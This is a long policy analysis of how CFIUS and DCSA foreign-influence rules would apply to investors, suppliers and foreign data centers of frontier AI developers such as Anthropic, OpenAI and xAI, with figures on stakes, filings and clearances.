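Developers do most of their work on a model before it reaches a classified network. Anthropic's role is to train a model and supply it to the Pentagon or a contractor. A deployed Claude model does not change, so Anthropic has to train a new one to replace it. Cloud providers and the Pentagon run security tests on each new model and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. These tests might find unwanted behavior, but they cannot show whether a spy copied the weights from the training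 cluster before delivery.

Most research staff would also remain without clearances, because training a general-purpose model does not usually require access to classified information. OpenAI's cleared engineers and safety researchers could work beside colleagues who can read the same commercial weights but have never had a government background check. None of the four developers appears to publish how many of its employees hold clearances.

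The commercial copies of the models are probably the easiest to steal. Claude Gov models differ from the versions Anthropic sells to businesses, but a foreign intelligence service that wanted an advanced model could steal a commercial one without entering a classified network. OpenAI keeps its models in the cloud, so the military does not carry copies on drones or laptops, where an enemy might capture them. OpenAI chose this design mainly to control how the military uses its models, and the design does not protect the copies on its commercial servers.

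The Intercept describes no rules in the July 2025 agreements for protecting the developers' own weights, but the redacted passages could contain some.

Anthropic's facility clearance reaches beyond its classified work in one respect, because DCSA's checks on owners and key managers apply to the whole company. The court's order does not reveal what DCSA found, whether DCSA required a FOCI mitigation instrument, or which of Anthropic's directors have clearances.

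## How does CFIUS review of foreign investment differ, and what has it done in AI?

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews transactions rather than companies, so it can act on a foreign stake in an AI developer that has no clearance or government customers. But it usually examines a stake only once, around the time of purchase, and has no authority over many small stakes.

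The Treasury chairs the committee, whose other members include the Departments of Defense, Justice, Commerce and Energy. Its powers come from section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which Congress expanded in 2018. The detailed rules are in Part 800 of Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

### Which investments CFIUS can review

CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign investor control of an American business. Control means the power to decide important matters, whether or not the investor uses it, so a large minority stake can be enough.

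Since the 2018 changes, CFIUS can also review some investments that bring no control. Federal Register's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020), the notice of the final rule, limits these to businesses involved with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The rules call such a company a "TID U.S. business", for technology, infrastructure and data. CFIUS can review a minority investment in one if the investor gets any of the following:

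- access to important technical information that is not public;
- a board seat, the right to nominate a director, or the right to observe board meetings;
- a role, beyond voting its shares, in major decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data.

CFIUS review has no minimum ownership percentage. In one example in eCFR's *Mandatory declarations*, the text of section 800.401, a foreign company buys 4 percent of a critical technology manufacturer and gets the right to observe its board meetings. CFIUS can review that purchase, but it could not if the 4 percent came with no control and none of the listed rights.

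Personal data could bring an AI developer within these rules even if its models are not critical technology. The Part 800 definitions, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, treat identifiable health information as sensitive, generally if a business collects it on more than a million people. A developer could easily meet that test if users discuss their illnesses with its chatbot.

### Filing, deadlines and the President's decision

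Most filings are voluntary, but parties file because clearance brings a "safe harbor", meaning the government will not normally review the deal again. Without clearance, a deal can remain open to challenge for years. In July 2025, President Trump prohibited a Chinese group's acquisition of Jupiter Systems, as Mondaq's *Foreign Investment Into The United States* describes. The group had completed the purchase in 2020.

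Filing is mandatory when an investor acquires at least 25 percent of the votes in an American TID business and a foreign government holds at least 49 percent of the votes in that investor.

The parties must also file if the investor is getting control or one of the listed rights, and the business makes critical technology that would require a US license to export to the investor. The investor's own shareholders can also trigger this requirement. In one of the regulation's examples, exports to the investor's country need no license, but a national of a country for which a license is required owns 25 percent of the investor's voting shares, so the parties must file.

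A venture capital fund managed by Americans can avoid mandatory filing even if some of its money is foreign. But if a foreign partner in the fund receives the company's private technical information, that partner's indirect investment needs its own filing.

When a filing is mandatory, the parties must submit it at least 30 days before they complete the deal. They can submit a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days, or a full notice. A notice starts a 45-day review, which CFIUS can follow with a 45-day investigation and, in extraordinary circumstances, a 15-day extension. The President then has 15 days to decide, so the process can take up to 120 days.

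In practice, a CFIUS review can take longer because parties can withdraw a notice and file again. According to CFIUS's annual report to Congress for 2025, parties withdrew 61 of that year's 207 notices and refiled 51 of them. Most wanted more time to consider the conditions CFIUS proposed. Government shutdowns also paused deadlines for more than 120 days in total.

CFIUS can impose conditions, but only the President can prohibit a deal or order an investor to sell. He did so twice for deals notified in 2025. CFIUS review also stops deals without a presidential order. In seven other cases, the parties abandoned their deals after CFIUS found that no conditions would be adequate or proposed conditions they would not accept.

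### What a national security agreement contains

A national security agreement can include many of the measures that DCSA uses to mitigate FOCI. It may require a government-approved security officer or director, a security committee, separate computer networks, or even a proxy agreement or voting trust. It can also limit which staff may enter certain buildings, restrict communication with the investor, and require government consent before the investor buys more shares.

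Unlike a FOCI mitigation instrument, a national security agreement can directly restrict access to a company's own trade secrets. CFIUS could therefore require a developer to keep a foreign investor away from its model weights. However, the law limits CFIUS's conditions to risks that arise from the transaction. For example, CFIUS could not respond to a Saudi investment by demanding background checks on every researcher to guard against Chinese spies unconnected to the investor.

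Some agreements go well beyond security. When Nippon Steel bought United States Steel in 2025, it signed one that gave the US government a "golden share", and it pledged to invest $11 billion and make no layoffs, according to Mondaq.

The Treasury and at least one other agency are responsible for checking compliance with each agreement signed since 2019. They rely on company reports, outside auditors and monitors, and inspections. CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions at the end of 2025, but its agencies made only 40 site visits that year. They made 79 the year before, according to National Law Review's *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report*. At the 2025 rate, each company would be visited about once every six years, even less often than DCSA reviews cleared facilities.

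If a company breaks an agreement, CFIUS can fine it or start a new review, and if the breach is serious, the parties can lose their safe harbor. The committee formally found two violations in 2025, both for failing to make a mandatory filing. Mondaq's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* found no other reported enforcement actions or penalties. This does not show that companies are complying, because CFIUS acknowledges that many violations do not lead to a penalty, and with so few visits it could miss others.

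### CFIUS review and FOCI mitigation compared

| | FOCI mitigation | CFIUS review |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The company needs classified information and has significant foreign ties | A foreign investor gets control, or certain rights in a TID business |
| Duration | As long as the company has its clearance and the foreign ties remain | A single review, plus monitoring if there is an agreement |
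| Who is bound | The cleared company, and usually the foreign owner | The parties that sign the agreement, including the investor |
| What it protects | Classified information and contracts | Any national security interest that the deal puts at risk |
| Passive stakes | The company must disclose 5 percent of any class of stock | Outside CFIUS's authority |
| Foreign loans and customers | The company must disclose them | Normally outside CFIUS's authority |
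| Strongest penalty | Loss of the clearance | A presidential order to sell |

A foreign stake in Alder Point Software, the hypothetical Ohio company, could fall under one system but not the other. If a German machine maker bought 6 percent of its shares, without votes or other rights, Alder Point would have to disclose this to DCSA to get a clearance, but CFIUS could not review the purchase. If Alder Point gave up classified work and the German company bought 60 percent, CFIUS could review the deal but DCSA would have no role.

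The two systems overlap when a cleared company has a foreign owner. Section 800.401 waives the mandatory filing for critical technology if the foreign investor holds its stake entirely through a company that has a facility clearance and one of the four agreements that DCSA uses to limit foreign owners. A board resolution is not enough. CFIUS can still review the investment, and the waiver does not cover the separate filing requirement for foreign governments.

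### Rain AI and Cerebras

Rain AI, a Silicon Valley start-up backed by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman, designed chips that imitate the brain. Prosperity7, a venture capital fund belonging to the Saudi state oil company Aramco, was a lead investor in the start-up's $25 million funding round in 2022. Bloomberg's *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023) reported that CFIUS had told Prosperity7 to unwind the deal, and that the fund had sold its shares. Grep VC, an American investment firm, bought them, according to EnterpriseAM.

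This account comes from unnamed sources, and CFIUS has not publicly explained its reasons. It may have worried about Saudi access to the chip designs, or about the designs reaching China through Saudi Arabia. If the account is correct, CFIUS was willing to force an investor out of a small start-up after the investment was complete. AI developers have since sold far larger stakes to Gulf investors.

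The case of Cerebras, another California chipmaker, ended differently. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, agreed to buy $335 million of Cerebras shares by April 2025. The purchase would have given G42 more than 5 percent of the company, according to GovCon Wire's *Cerebras Likely to Delay Plans of Going Public*. G42 was also Cerebras's largest customer, accounting for 83 percent of its revenue in 2023.

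Both companies voluntarily notified CFIUS. They then changed the deal so that G42 would receive non-voting shares, and argued that the purchase no longer needed a review. NBC Miami, drawing on the chipmaker's prospectus, reports that they withdrew their notice, while GovCon Wire describes a revised filing.

Despite the change, the review was still delaying Cerebras's stock market listing, CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as US national security review drags on* (2025) reported on 25 March 2025. The article added that G42 had to cut its close ties with the Chinese company Huawei and sign a national security agreement with the United States before Microsoft could invest $1.5 billion in it. On 31 March, Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025).

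The companies had a reasonable legal argument, because non-voting shares do not by themselves give an investor control. But CFIUS could still have reviewed the deal if G42 had received private technical information through its investment. Nothing public shows which rights G42 kept or whether Cerebras accepted any conditions.

The case also shows a gap in CFIUS's authority. A customer that provides 83 percent of a company's revenue has great influence over it, even without owning shares. DCSA's form includes a question about such customers. CFIUS can consider such a relationship when reviewing an investment, but the sales alone would not normally let it start a review.

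### Foreign investment in model developers

There appears to be no public record of CFIUS reviewing an investment in a frontier AI developer in 2025 or 2026. This is weak evidence that no such review took place, because the law generally requires CFIUS to keep even the existence of a filing confidential.

One investment CFIUS might have examined was the Qatar Investment Authority's purchase in Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025, reported in Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic's record $13B funding round* (2025). At the reported valuation of $183 billion, the entire round amounted to about 7 percent of the company, and Qatar was one of more than a dozen investors, so its purchase in that round was far below the 25 percent at which government backing makes a filing mandatory. CFIUS counted one filing from Qatar in 2025, a declaration, but did not name the company involved.

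Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before xAI merged with SpaceX. Semafor's *Saudi's HUMAIN invests $3B in Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reports that Humain became "a significant minority shareholder" and that its stake has since become SpaceX shares. Humain and xAI also plan to develop a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia and deploy Grok models there. As with G42 and Cerebras, the business relationship could matter more than the shares, since running a model in Saudi Arabia may require a copy of the weights there.

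Small stakes can also be hard to find. ProPublica's *Before SpaceX IPO, investors in China secretly acquired stakes* (Elliott and Kaplan, 2026) reports that one previously undisclosed SpaceX investor has ties to Chinese military contractors. ProPublica had to go to court to get this information. Even an investor like that would be outside CFIUS's authority if its stake brought no control and none of the listed rights.

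Companies can refuse foreign investment themselves. The Business Times' *China investors being shut out as some American AI firms* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that SpaceX and other American AI companies were excluding Chinese investors from their stock market listings.

CFIUS also uses tips, news articles, commercial databases and classified information to look for unreported deals. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible cases, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for filings in nine. These figures are consistent with careful selection, but they do not measure how many important investments it missed.

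### Do export controls on a model make filing mandatory?

Export controls could make filing mandatory for some investments, depending on the legal form of the control. The definition of critical technologies includes items that the Commerce Department puts on its export control list for certain reasons, such as national security or regional stability. It also includes emerging technologies that the government controls under a separate 2018 law. If the department listed a model for one of these reasons, the model's developer would become a critical technology business.

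A restriction on one company's models might not have the same effect. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and it later lifted the restrictions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). An order to a single company can require it to get a license without adding its product to the list. Such an order alone would probably not make the models critical technology, because section 800.401 applies the license test only to products that already meet that definition.

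The filing requirement generally depends on whether a product is critical technology when the parties sign a binding agreement. An export control that began in June would not require an investor who signed in May to file, even if the deal closed in July. CFIUS could still review the investment if it gave the investor control of the company or other relevant rights.

The investor's country determines whether a license would be needed. A control on exports to every country would affect almost all foreign investors, but one aimed at China would not affect most investors from allied countries. Passive investors would remain exempt under either control, so sovereign wealth funds could still buy small stakes without filing if they received no board rights or technical information.

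Some developers may already be critical technology businesses because their software contains controlled encryption. The encryption alone often does not make a CFIUS filing mandatory, because section 800.401 exempts products that qualify for a common export exception for encryption.

### A fast track for allied investors

The Trump administration wants to make investment easier for allies and harder for adversaries. Its America First Investment Policy of February 2025 called for a fast-track process for investors from allied and partner countries, including sovereign wealth funds. According to Pillsbury, these investors would have to "avoid partnering with United States foreign adversaries".

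The Treasury responded with the Known Investor Program, which it announced in May 2025 and began as a pilot that year. CFIUS collects detailed information about frequent investors before they propose a deal, so that it has less to check afterwards. In February 2026 the Treasury asked the public to comment on its plans for the program. Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) notes that the proposed criteria cover an investor's ties to sanctioned parties or adversary countries and its history with CFIUS, but do not formally limit the program to certain countries.

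In September 2026, Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official in charge of investment security, said he expected the fast-track program to start early in 2027. He told The National, in *US expects to roll out fast-track foreign investment programme next year* (2026), that it would not formally change the review timetable. The pilot remained open only to invited investors, whose names are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes the Gulf funds that invest in AI developers.

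Even a trusted investor can have an owner that raises security concerns. CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* describes a German drug company that tried to buy another German company with operations in the United States. CFIUS raised concerns because a Chinese investment firm owned the buyer. CFIUS could use the Known Investor Program to find such links earlier, but it would need to keep checking as ownership changes.

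Pilkerton argues that knowing the investor in advance will let officials concentrate on the terms of each deal. This would suit AI developers because a friendly investor with access to model weights could be a greater risk than a less trusted one with a few passive shares.

The same policy, however, aims to use national security agreements less and to shorten them. CFIUS cleared 7 percent of notices with an agreement in 2025, down from 23 percent in 2022, according to National Law Review. The decline could mean CFIUS is dropping unnecessary conditions, but if it cleared an investment in an AI developer without an agreement, it would have no lasting power to check whether the investor gets access to the weights.

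## What would the foreign-influence test find at today's AI developers?

No foreign investor is publicly known to control OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Alphabet or Meta. If DCSA tested all five for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), it would probably not require a voting trust or proxy agreement at any of them. But each company would have to answer yes to several questions on SF 328, the form on foreign ties, mainly because of its foreign customers, suppliers and partners.

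More is known about some developers' shareholders than others'. Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, are publicly listed, so they must disclose their largest shareholders. OpenAI is private and does not plan to list its shares before 2027, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz's *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. The table shows the main foreign investors. "Undisclosed" means no reliable figure appears to be public.

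| Developer | Foreign investor | Size and date | Votes and board rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor | About 11 percent at the end of 2025, with another $30 billion pledged in February 2026 | No known board seat; contractual rights undisclosed |
| OpenAI | MGX, a state-backed Abu Dhabi fund | First invested in October 2024; stake undisclosed | Undisclosed |
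| Anthropic | GIC, a Singapore sovereign wealth fund | More than $4.5 billion since 2025; stake undisclosed | No known board seat |
| Anthropic | Qatar Investment Authority | First invested in September 2025; stake undisclosed | No known board seat |
| Anthropic | MGX | Invested in February 2026; stake undisclosed | No known board seat |
| Anthropic | TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker | Bought shares in November 2026; amount undisclosed | No known board seat |
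| xAI and SpaceX | Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company | $3 billion in xAI in early 2026, since converted to SpaceX shares | Undisclosed |
| xAI and SpaceX | Qatar Investment Authority and MGX | Invested in xAI before the merger; stakes undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Alphabet | Norway's sovereign wealth fund | Roughly 1 percent | Ordinary votes |
| Meta | Norway's sovereign wealth fund | Roughly 1 percent | Ordinary votes |

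### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The next day, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had closed the offering of 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each and a private sale of shares to other companies.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of stock:

- Class A, which the public can buy, carries one vote per share.
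- Class N has the same financial rights but no votes. Its holders are mainly business partners, and the shares generally become Class A when a holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.
- Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, which elects a majority of the directors.
- Class F is a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. It belongs to a company that the seven co-founders organized.
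- Class E gives employees votes on a few limited matters.

The trust's share elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The founders' Class F share is enough to decide the other three elections. Even a foreign buyer of every Class A share would have only 49.9 percent of the general votes and could not elect any director without the founders or the trust. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so no single founder controls it. For question 4 on SF 328, which concerns power over directors and decisions, DCSA would look mainly at the founders, the trustees and any private agreements with investors.

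Anthropic's ownership tables name no foreign investor with a large stake. The two largest outside holders, Amazon with 14.6 percent and Google with 13.4 percent, are American and hold only non-voting Class N shares (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). The prospectus does not individually name investors that hold less than 5 percent and did not sell shares in the offering, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* notes. That leaves out GIC, which has invested more than $4.5 billion, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in the same article.

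GIC's stake is probably too small to require a yes to question 1, which covers foreign holdings of 5 percent or more of any class of shares. At Anthropic's September 2025 valuation of $183 billion, $4.5 billion would have bought about 2.5 percent of the company. GIC bought at least some of its shares later, at higher prices, so its actual stake is probably lower. Class A makes up only a little over half of all the shares, so GIC's share of Class A could be nearly twice its share of the company, but that would still be about 4.4 percent at most.

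The answer could change if Anthropic combined investors from the same country, as the form's instructions require. GIC and Temasek, which both belong to Singapore's government, invested in Anthropic's February 2026 funding round. Abu Dhabi has also invested in the company through more than one investor. In 2024, a subsidiary of Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, bought about $500 million of Anthropic shares, then roughly 3 percent of the company, from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Later funding rounds diluted those shares, and it is unclear whether Mubadala still has them. Mubadala is also a founding partner of MGX.

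TSMC's purchase is easier to put a limit on. TSMC was one of seven companies that bought $26 billion of shares at the offering price. Google bought about $10 billion and Nvidia was due to buy another $10 billion, which would leave about $6 billion for TSMC and four American companies. If TSMC had bought all of that, it would own about half a percent of Anthropic, and less than 2 percent of the Class N shares if its shares were in that class. TSMC would matter to a FOCI review mostly because Anthropic depends on the chips it makes.

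### What happens when anyone can buy the shares

A stock market listing does not exempt a company from SF 328, but FOCI rules mainly address shareholders who have enough votes or other rights to influence management. Thousands of unconnected foreign savers usually have neither. The instruction to combine holders from one country could still cover them if read literally. If British pension funds and individuals together held 5 percent of Class A, Anthropic might have to answer yes to question 1, but DCSA would have little reason to require mitigation.

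Buying 5 percent of Class A would cost about $31 billion at the offering price. This estimate assumes a class of roughly 7.4 billion shares, the total implied by Financial Express's figures for each founder's stake after the offering (about 3.2 percent of the class, or around 240 million shares). Securities law requires investors to report publicly when they pass 5 percent of a listed class of voting shares, so Anthropic and DCSA would normally learn of such a purchase.

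They could more easily miss smaller stakes and non-voting ones. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report that some early investors were marketing their holdings through special purpose vehicles, companies that pool money to buy a particular asset. Anthropic might know the vehicle's name but not who had invested in it. ProPublica found that an investor with ties to Chinese military contractors had held SpaceX shares for years before the public learned of it.

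Anthropic's ownership could also change quickly. Most holders cannot sell all their shares for up to 180 days, and the founders and holders of more than 0.5 percent face limits of up to a year. The Tech Portal reports that holders can sell about 3.6 billion shares before those periods end. If Amazon sold its entire stake to one foreign buyer, the shares would convert to Class A and give the buyer about a tenth of the general votes. The buyer could not elect a director, but Anthropic would have to report the change to DCSA.

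The risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus deal more with what foreign investors might learn than with their votes. *The China Clause*, a newsletter analysis of the prospectus (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), reports that they include a Justice Department rule that has restricted certain data transfers since April 2025. The rule can stop Anthropic from giving that data to partners, employees and investors who are in China or have certain ties to it. Anthropic also describes its model weights as a valuable target for state-sponsored espionage.

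According to the same risk factors, Anthropic has voluntarily disclosed failures to comply with trade controls, and outsiders have got around its restrictions. DCSA would have to consider this because a company's compliance record is one of the eight factors in a FOCI decision. Voluntary disclosure would probably count in Anthropic's favor, but DCSA would need to know what happened and whether a foreign company received controlled technology.

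### OpenAI's largest foreign investor

SoftBank is the clearest case for mitigation at any of the five developers. Its stake is more than twice the 5 percent threshold, and it expected to own about 13 percent after investing the $30 billion it pledged in February 2026.

OpenAI's structure limits what SoftBank can do with those shares. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation held about 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the rest. The foundation can also appoint and remove all the directors, so SoftBank cannot elect one with its votes alone.

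Private investors can still obtain rights by contract, such as a veto over issuing new shares or regular access to company information. OpenAI has not published its full agreement with SoftBank. A veto over the budget would matter more to DCSA than a few percent more of the shares.

The two companies also do a lot of business together. In February 2025, SoftBank announced that its group would spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products. Spending that much would put SoftBank over the 5 percent revenue threshold in question 7 unless OpenAI's annual revenue was more than $60 billion. OpenAI would also have to answer yes to question 2, on significant stakes in foreign companies, because of their joint venture in Japan. SoftBank is also a founding investor in Stargate, OpenAI's data center project, and SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, chairs it.

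Each of these ties could be acceptable on its own, but DCSA would have to consider them together. SoftBank is a shareholder, customer and business partner, which gives it more influence than its percentage stake alone would. But SoftBank is also a private company from an allied country, so DCSA would probably see it as less of a risk than a government-owned investor with the same rights.

### xAI inside SpaceX

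When xAI merged with SpaceX, its foreign shareholders received smaller stakes in a much larger company. SpaceX was worth about $1.77 trillion when it went public in June 2026, according to The Tech Portal. Even if Humain's $3 billion investment had tripled in value by then, it would have amounted to about half a percent of SpaceX.

Elon Musk controls SpaceX through shares with extra votes, so Humain and the Gulf funds cannot direct the company. If DCSA applied the test to SpaceX as a whole, it would probably find that foreign interests have little power over the board. If xAI operated as a separate cleared subsidiary, DCSA would assess both xAI and its parent, and would review xAI's own agreements with Humain.

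The main uncertainty is who else owns shares. An investor who hides a small stake behind several companies may not have any control, but the concealment itself would concern DCSA. The agency might not need to limit the investor's votes, but it would want to know whether SpaceX had given the investor technical information.

### Alphabet and Meta

Founders also control the two older listed companies. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have a majority of Alphabet's votes, and Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of Meta's. The companies' foreign shareholders are mostly pension funds, asset managers and individuals with small stakes and no special rights.

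Both companies would nevertheless answer yes to question 7, which concerns foreign income. Alphabet earns about half of its revenue outside the United States. Meta reported $18.35 billion of revenue from China in 2024, about 11 percent of its total, even though China blocks its main social networks. This revenue comes from Chinese businesses that advertise to customers elsewhere. Suddenly losing these advertisers would hurt Meta, but because there are many of them, they would find it harder to apply pressure together than a single large customer would.

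Alphabet would also have to list its foreign subsidiaries, including one that is part of Google DeepMind, the London-based laboratory that develops Alphabet's most advanced models. Alphabet is an American company and owns the laboratory, so this is not foreign ownership that needs mitigation. But Alphabet could not reduce its foreign ties just by replacing a shareholder, because some of the people and computers involved in its models are abroad.

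A separate subsidiary for government work would be a more practical response to the two companies' foreign revenue. Google already has one, Google Public Sector. DCSA could require the subsidiary to keep classified information from the rest of the company, but the main models would still be developed outside the subsidiary.

### Suppliers, customers and lenders

Computing contracts give a few companies potential influence over Anthropic even when they own no shares. Most of the companies are American:

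| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
| SpaceX's AI business | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion by April 2036 |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion in total by 2034 |
| Microsoft | $31 billion |

Lichtenberg gives the Google and Amazon figures. The SpaceX figure comes from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and the others come from a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

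Nscale is British, so Anthropic would have to disclose its contract under question 5 and probably its payment obligations under question 6. The figures do not show how much of the $86 billion is for Nscale. DCSA would also need to learn where Nscale's computers are, who maintains them and whether Nscale could cut off service in a dispute. The five standard instruments would help little because they limit owners rather than suppliers. Anthropic could instead negotiate restrictions on access to the machines and arrange another source of computing power.

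The SpaceX contract creates an indirect tie that could easily go unreported on the form. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, and it has to put its weights on the machines to run its models there. SpaceX is an American company, so the contract is not with a foreign person, even though Saudi and other foreign investors own part of it. The risk to Anthropic's weights depends less on those shares than on whether anyone working for SpaceX or its partners can access the machines.

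Dependence on TSMC is similarly hard to capture. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic identifies this dependence as a significant vulnerability, because a conflict, blockade or natural disaster in Taiwan could interrupt the supply of chips. But TSMC mostly makes the chips for American designers such as Nvidia, and developers buy or rent them from those companies and their customers. A developer could therefore depend heavily on TSMC without a TSMC contract to disclose.

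Anthropic's foreign revenue is probably also high enough to require a yes to question 7. In September 2025, the company said that almost 80 percent of consumer use of Claude was outside the United States. That figure measures use, not revenue, and much of Anthropic's revenue comes from business customers. About 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through American cloud companies' marketplaces, and DCSA might need to trace those sales to find the foreign customers.

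Public information about debt is also incomplete. According to thezvi, Anthropic has bonds rated one step below investment grade, but public accounts do not identify all the holders. A foreign bondholder with no special rights would be a minor concern, but a lender that could take shares or control of a data center after a missed payment would be a more serious one.

### Data centers in the Gulf

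OpenAI's best-known foreign data center project is Stargate UAE, which it announced in May 2025. The plan is for one gigawatt of computing power in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. G42, the Emirati company that invested in Cerebras, builds the site, and OpenAI and Oracle operate the computing cluster. SoftBank, Nvidia and Cisco are also partners.

This division gives American companies day-to-day control of the machines, but the local partner and government still have physical power over the site and may be able to control who enters, the electricity supply or the network connections outside the building. An Emirati order barring an OpenAI engineer from the site could have more effect than anything in OpenAI's ownership structure.

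OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly whether it will store the weights of its most capable models at the site. If it serves customers from the site, it will need to load at least the weights of the models it offers there. It could keep the weights encrypted until they reach a protected area of the chip, or offer only older models from the site. These measures would make theft harder, but someone with physical access could still look for flaws in the hardware or interfere with deliveries and repairs.

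The same questions apply to the data center that xAI and Humain plan in Saudi Arabia. Humain's access to the machines there would deserve more attention than its stake of less than 1 percent in SpaceX.

Google lets some customers run its Gemini models on equipment in their own buildings. Early customers for this service included Singaporean government agencies. Google uses encryption and protected hardware to keep customers from reading the weights, but the customer controls the room where the equipment is kept. Accounts of Anthropic's prospectus do not mention a comparable Gulf site.

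All of these foreign arrangements would be relevant to SF 328, at least under question 5. But DCSA would mainly want to know whether the foreign partner could influence the company's classified work in the United States. OpenAI could satisfy DCSA by separating that work from Stargate UAE, even if a copy of a commercial model remained in Abu Dhabi.

### Can passive investors have influence?

Gulf funds and other large investors can argue that they want a financial return, not a role in management. If they have no board seat, special votes or access to technical information, they cannot order a developer to hand over its weights. American founders, trusts or foundations make the decisions. Forcing such investors out would reduce the money available for American data centers without removing any existing means of getting the weights.

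This argument is strongest for investors in Anthropic, because its Class F and Class T shares prevent outsiders from choosing the board. But investors can have influence without votes. Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, yet they provide computing power, resell its models and compete with it. Anthropic acknowledges that these overlapping roles create conflicts of interest. A Gulf company with the same combination of shares and contracts would be more than a passive investor.

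Critics also point out that developers repeatedly need to raise money. An investor can influence executives without threatening them if they already know that an unwelcome decision could lose them the next investment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted to accept Gulf money without giving the investors other benefits, but he acknowledged in a staff memo leaked in July 2025 that the prospect of future investment could give them some soft power.

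SoftBank's 2025 investment agreement with OpenAI gave a foreign investor a way to influence a decision about who would control the company. The agreement would have reduced a planned $40 billion funding round to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI also had its own reasons to restructure, and other investors wanted the change too.

The FOCI factors could support both arguments. DCSA considers the source, nature and extent of a foreign interest, so it would treat a small non-voting stake differently from one with vetoes. It also considers government ownership, which counts against treating GIC, the Qatar Investment Authority, MGX and Humain like ordinary financial investors. Since FOCI includes power that an investor has never used, a contractual right to withhold promised money could count. The possibility of an investor declining to buy more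 shares is much weaker evidence, because every investor has that choice.

Anthropic can afford to refuse one foreign investor for now. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the stock market offering and private sale then raised about $118 billion before fees. Together, these sums are more than three times the $69.8 billion due within 12 months under its purchase and lease commitments. But its total commitments are about $895 billion, so it could need much more money later. OpenAI cannot yet sell shares on the stock market, so losing SoftBank as a repeat investor would probably be harder for it.

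### What investors would lose

The known facts point to light restrictions for most of the investors:

| Developer | Likely instrument | Certainty | Effect on foreign investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None, or a board resolution | Fairly high, unless investors have undisclosed contractual rights | They would keep their shares and any votes but could not influence classified work |
| OpenAI | A board resolution for SoftBank, or a security control agreement if it can choose a director | Moderate | SoftBank would keep its investment, but any director it chose would have no access to classified information |
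| xAI and SpaceX | None, or a board resolution | Moderate, because some shareholders may be hidden | Humain would keep its shares, but its business with xAI might need separate restrictions |
| Alphabet | None for its shareholders | High | No change |
| Meta | None for its shareholders | High | No change |

DCSA has already granted Anthropic a clearance, so it must have either found the company's foreign ties acceptable or required mitigation. But DCSA granted the clearance before the listing, and it may have to review the new ownership.

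SoftBank's contract with OpenAI could change the result more than any other undisclosed document. If the contract gave SoftBank no right to a director and no veto, a board resolution would have few practical consequences. A security control agreement would have more, because OpenAI would have to separate its networks from SoftBank's. The two companies could keep selling products together in Japan, but they would have to show DCSA how they kept that work separate from OpenAI's classified contracts.

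## Which directors and executives would have to be cleared?

DCSA would probably leave most investors in AI developers alone, but it would consider each director and senior executive individually. The chief executive, the chair of the board and two security officials would normally need clearances at the same level as the company's own. Most other directors could stay on the board without a clearance if the board formally excluded them from classified information. They would still share responsibility for the company, including the classified work they could not examine.

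### Which posts require a clearance

Under eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures*, the senior management official, the facility security officer and the insider threat program senior official must always be cleared. A company has little freedom in choosing the senior management official and could not name a figurehead, because the definition from the Office of the Secretary of Defense requires this person to have "ultimate authority over the facility's operations". DCSA's *Small Business FCL Briefing* (2024) states that the official is typically the chief executive or president.

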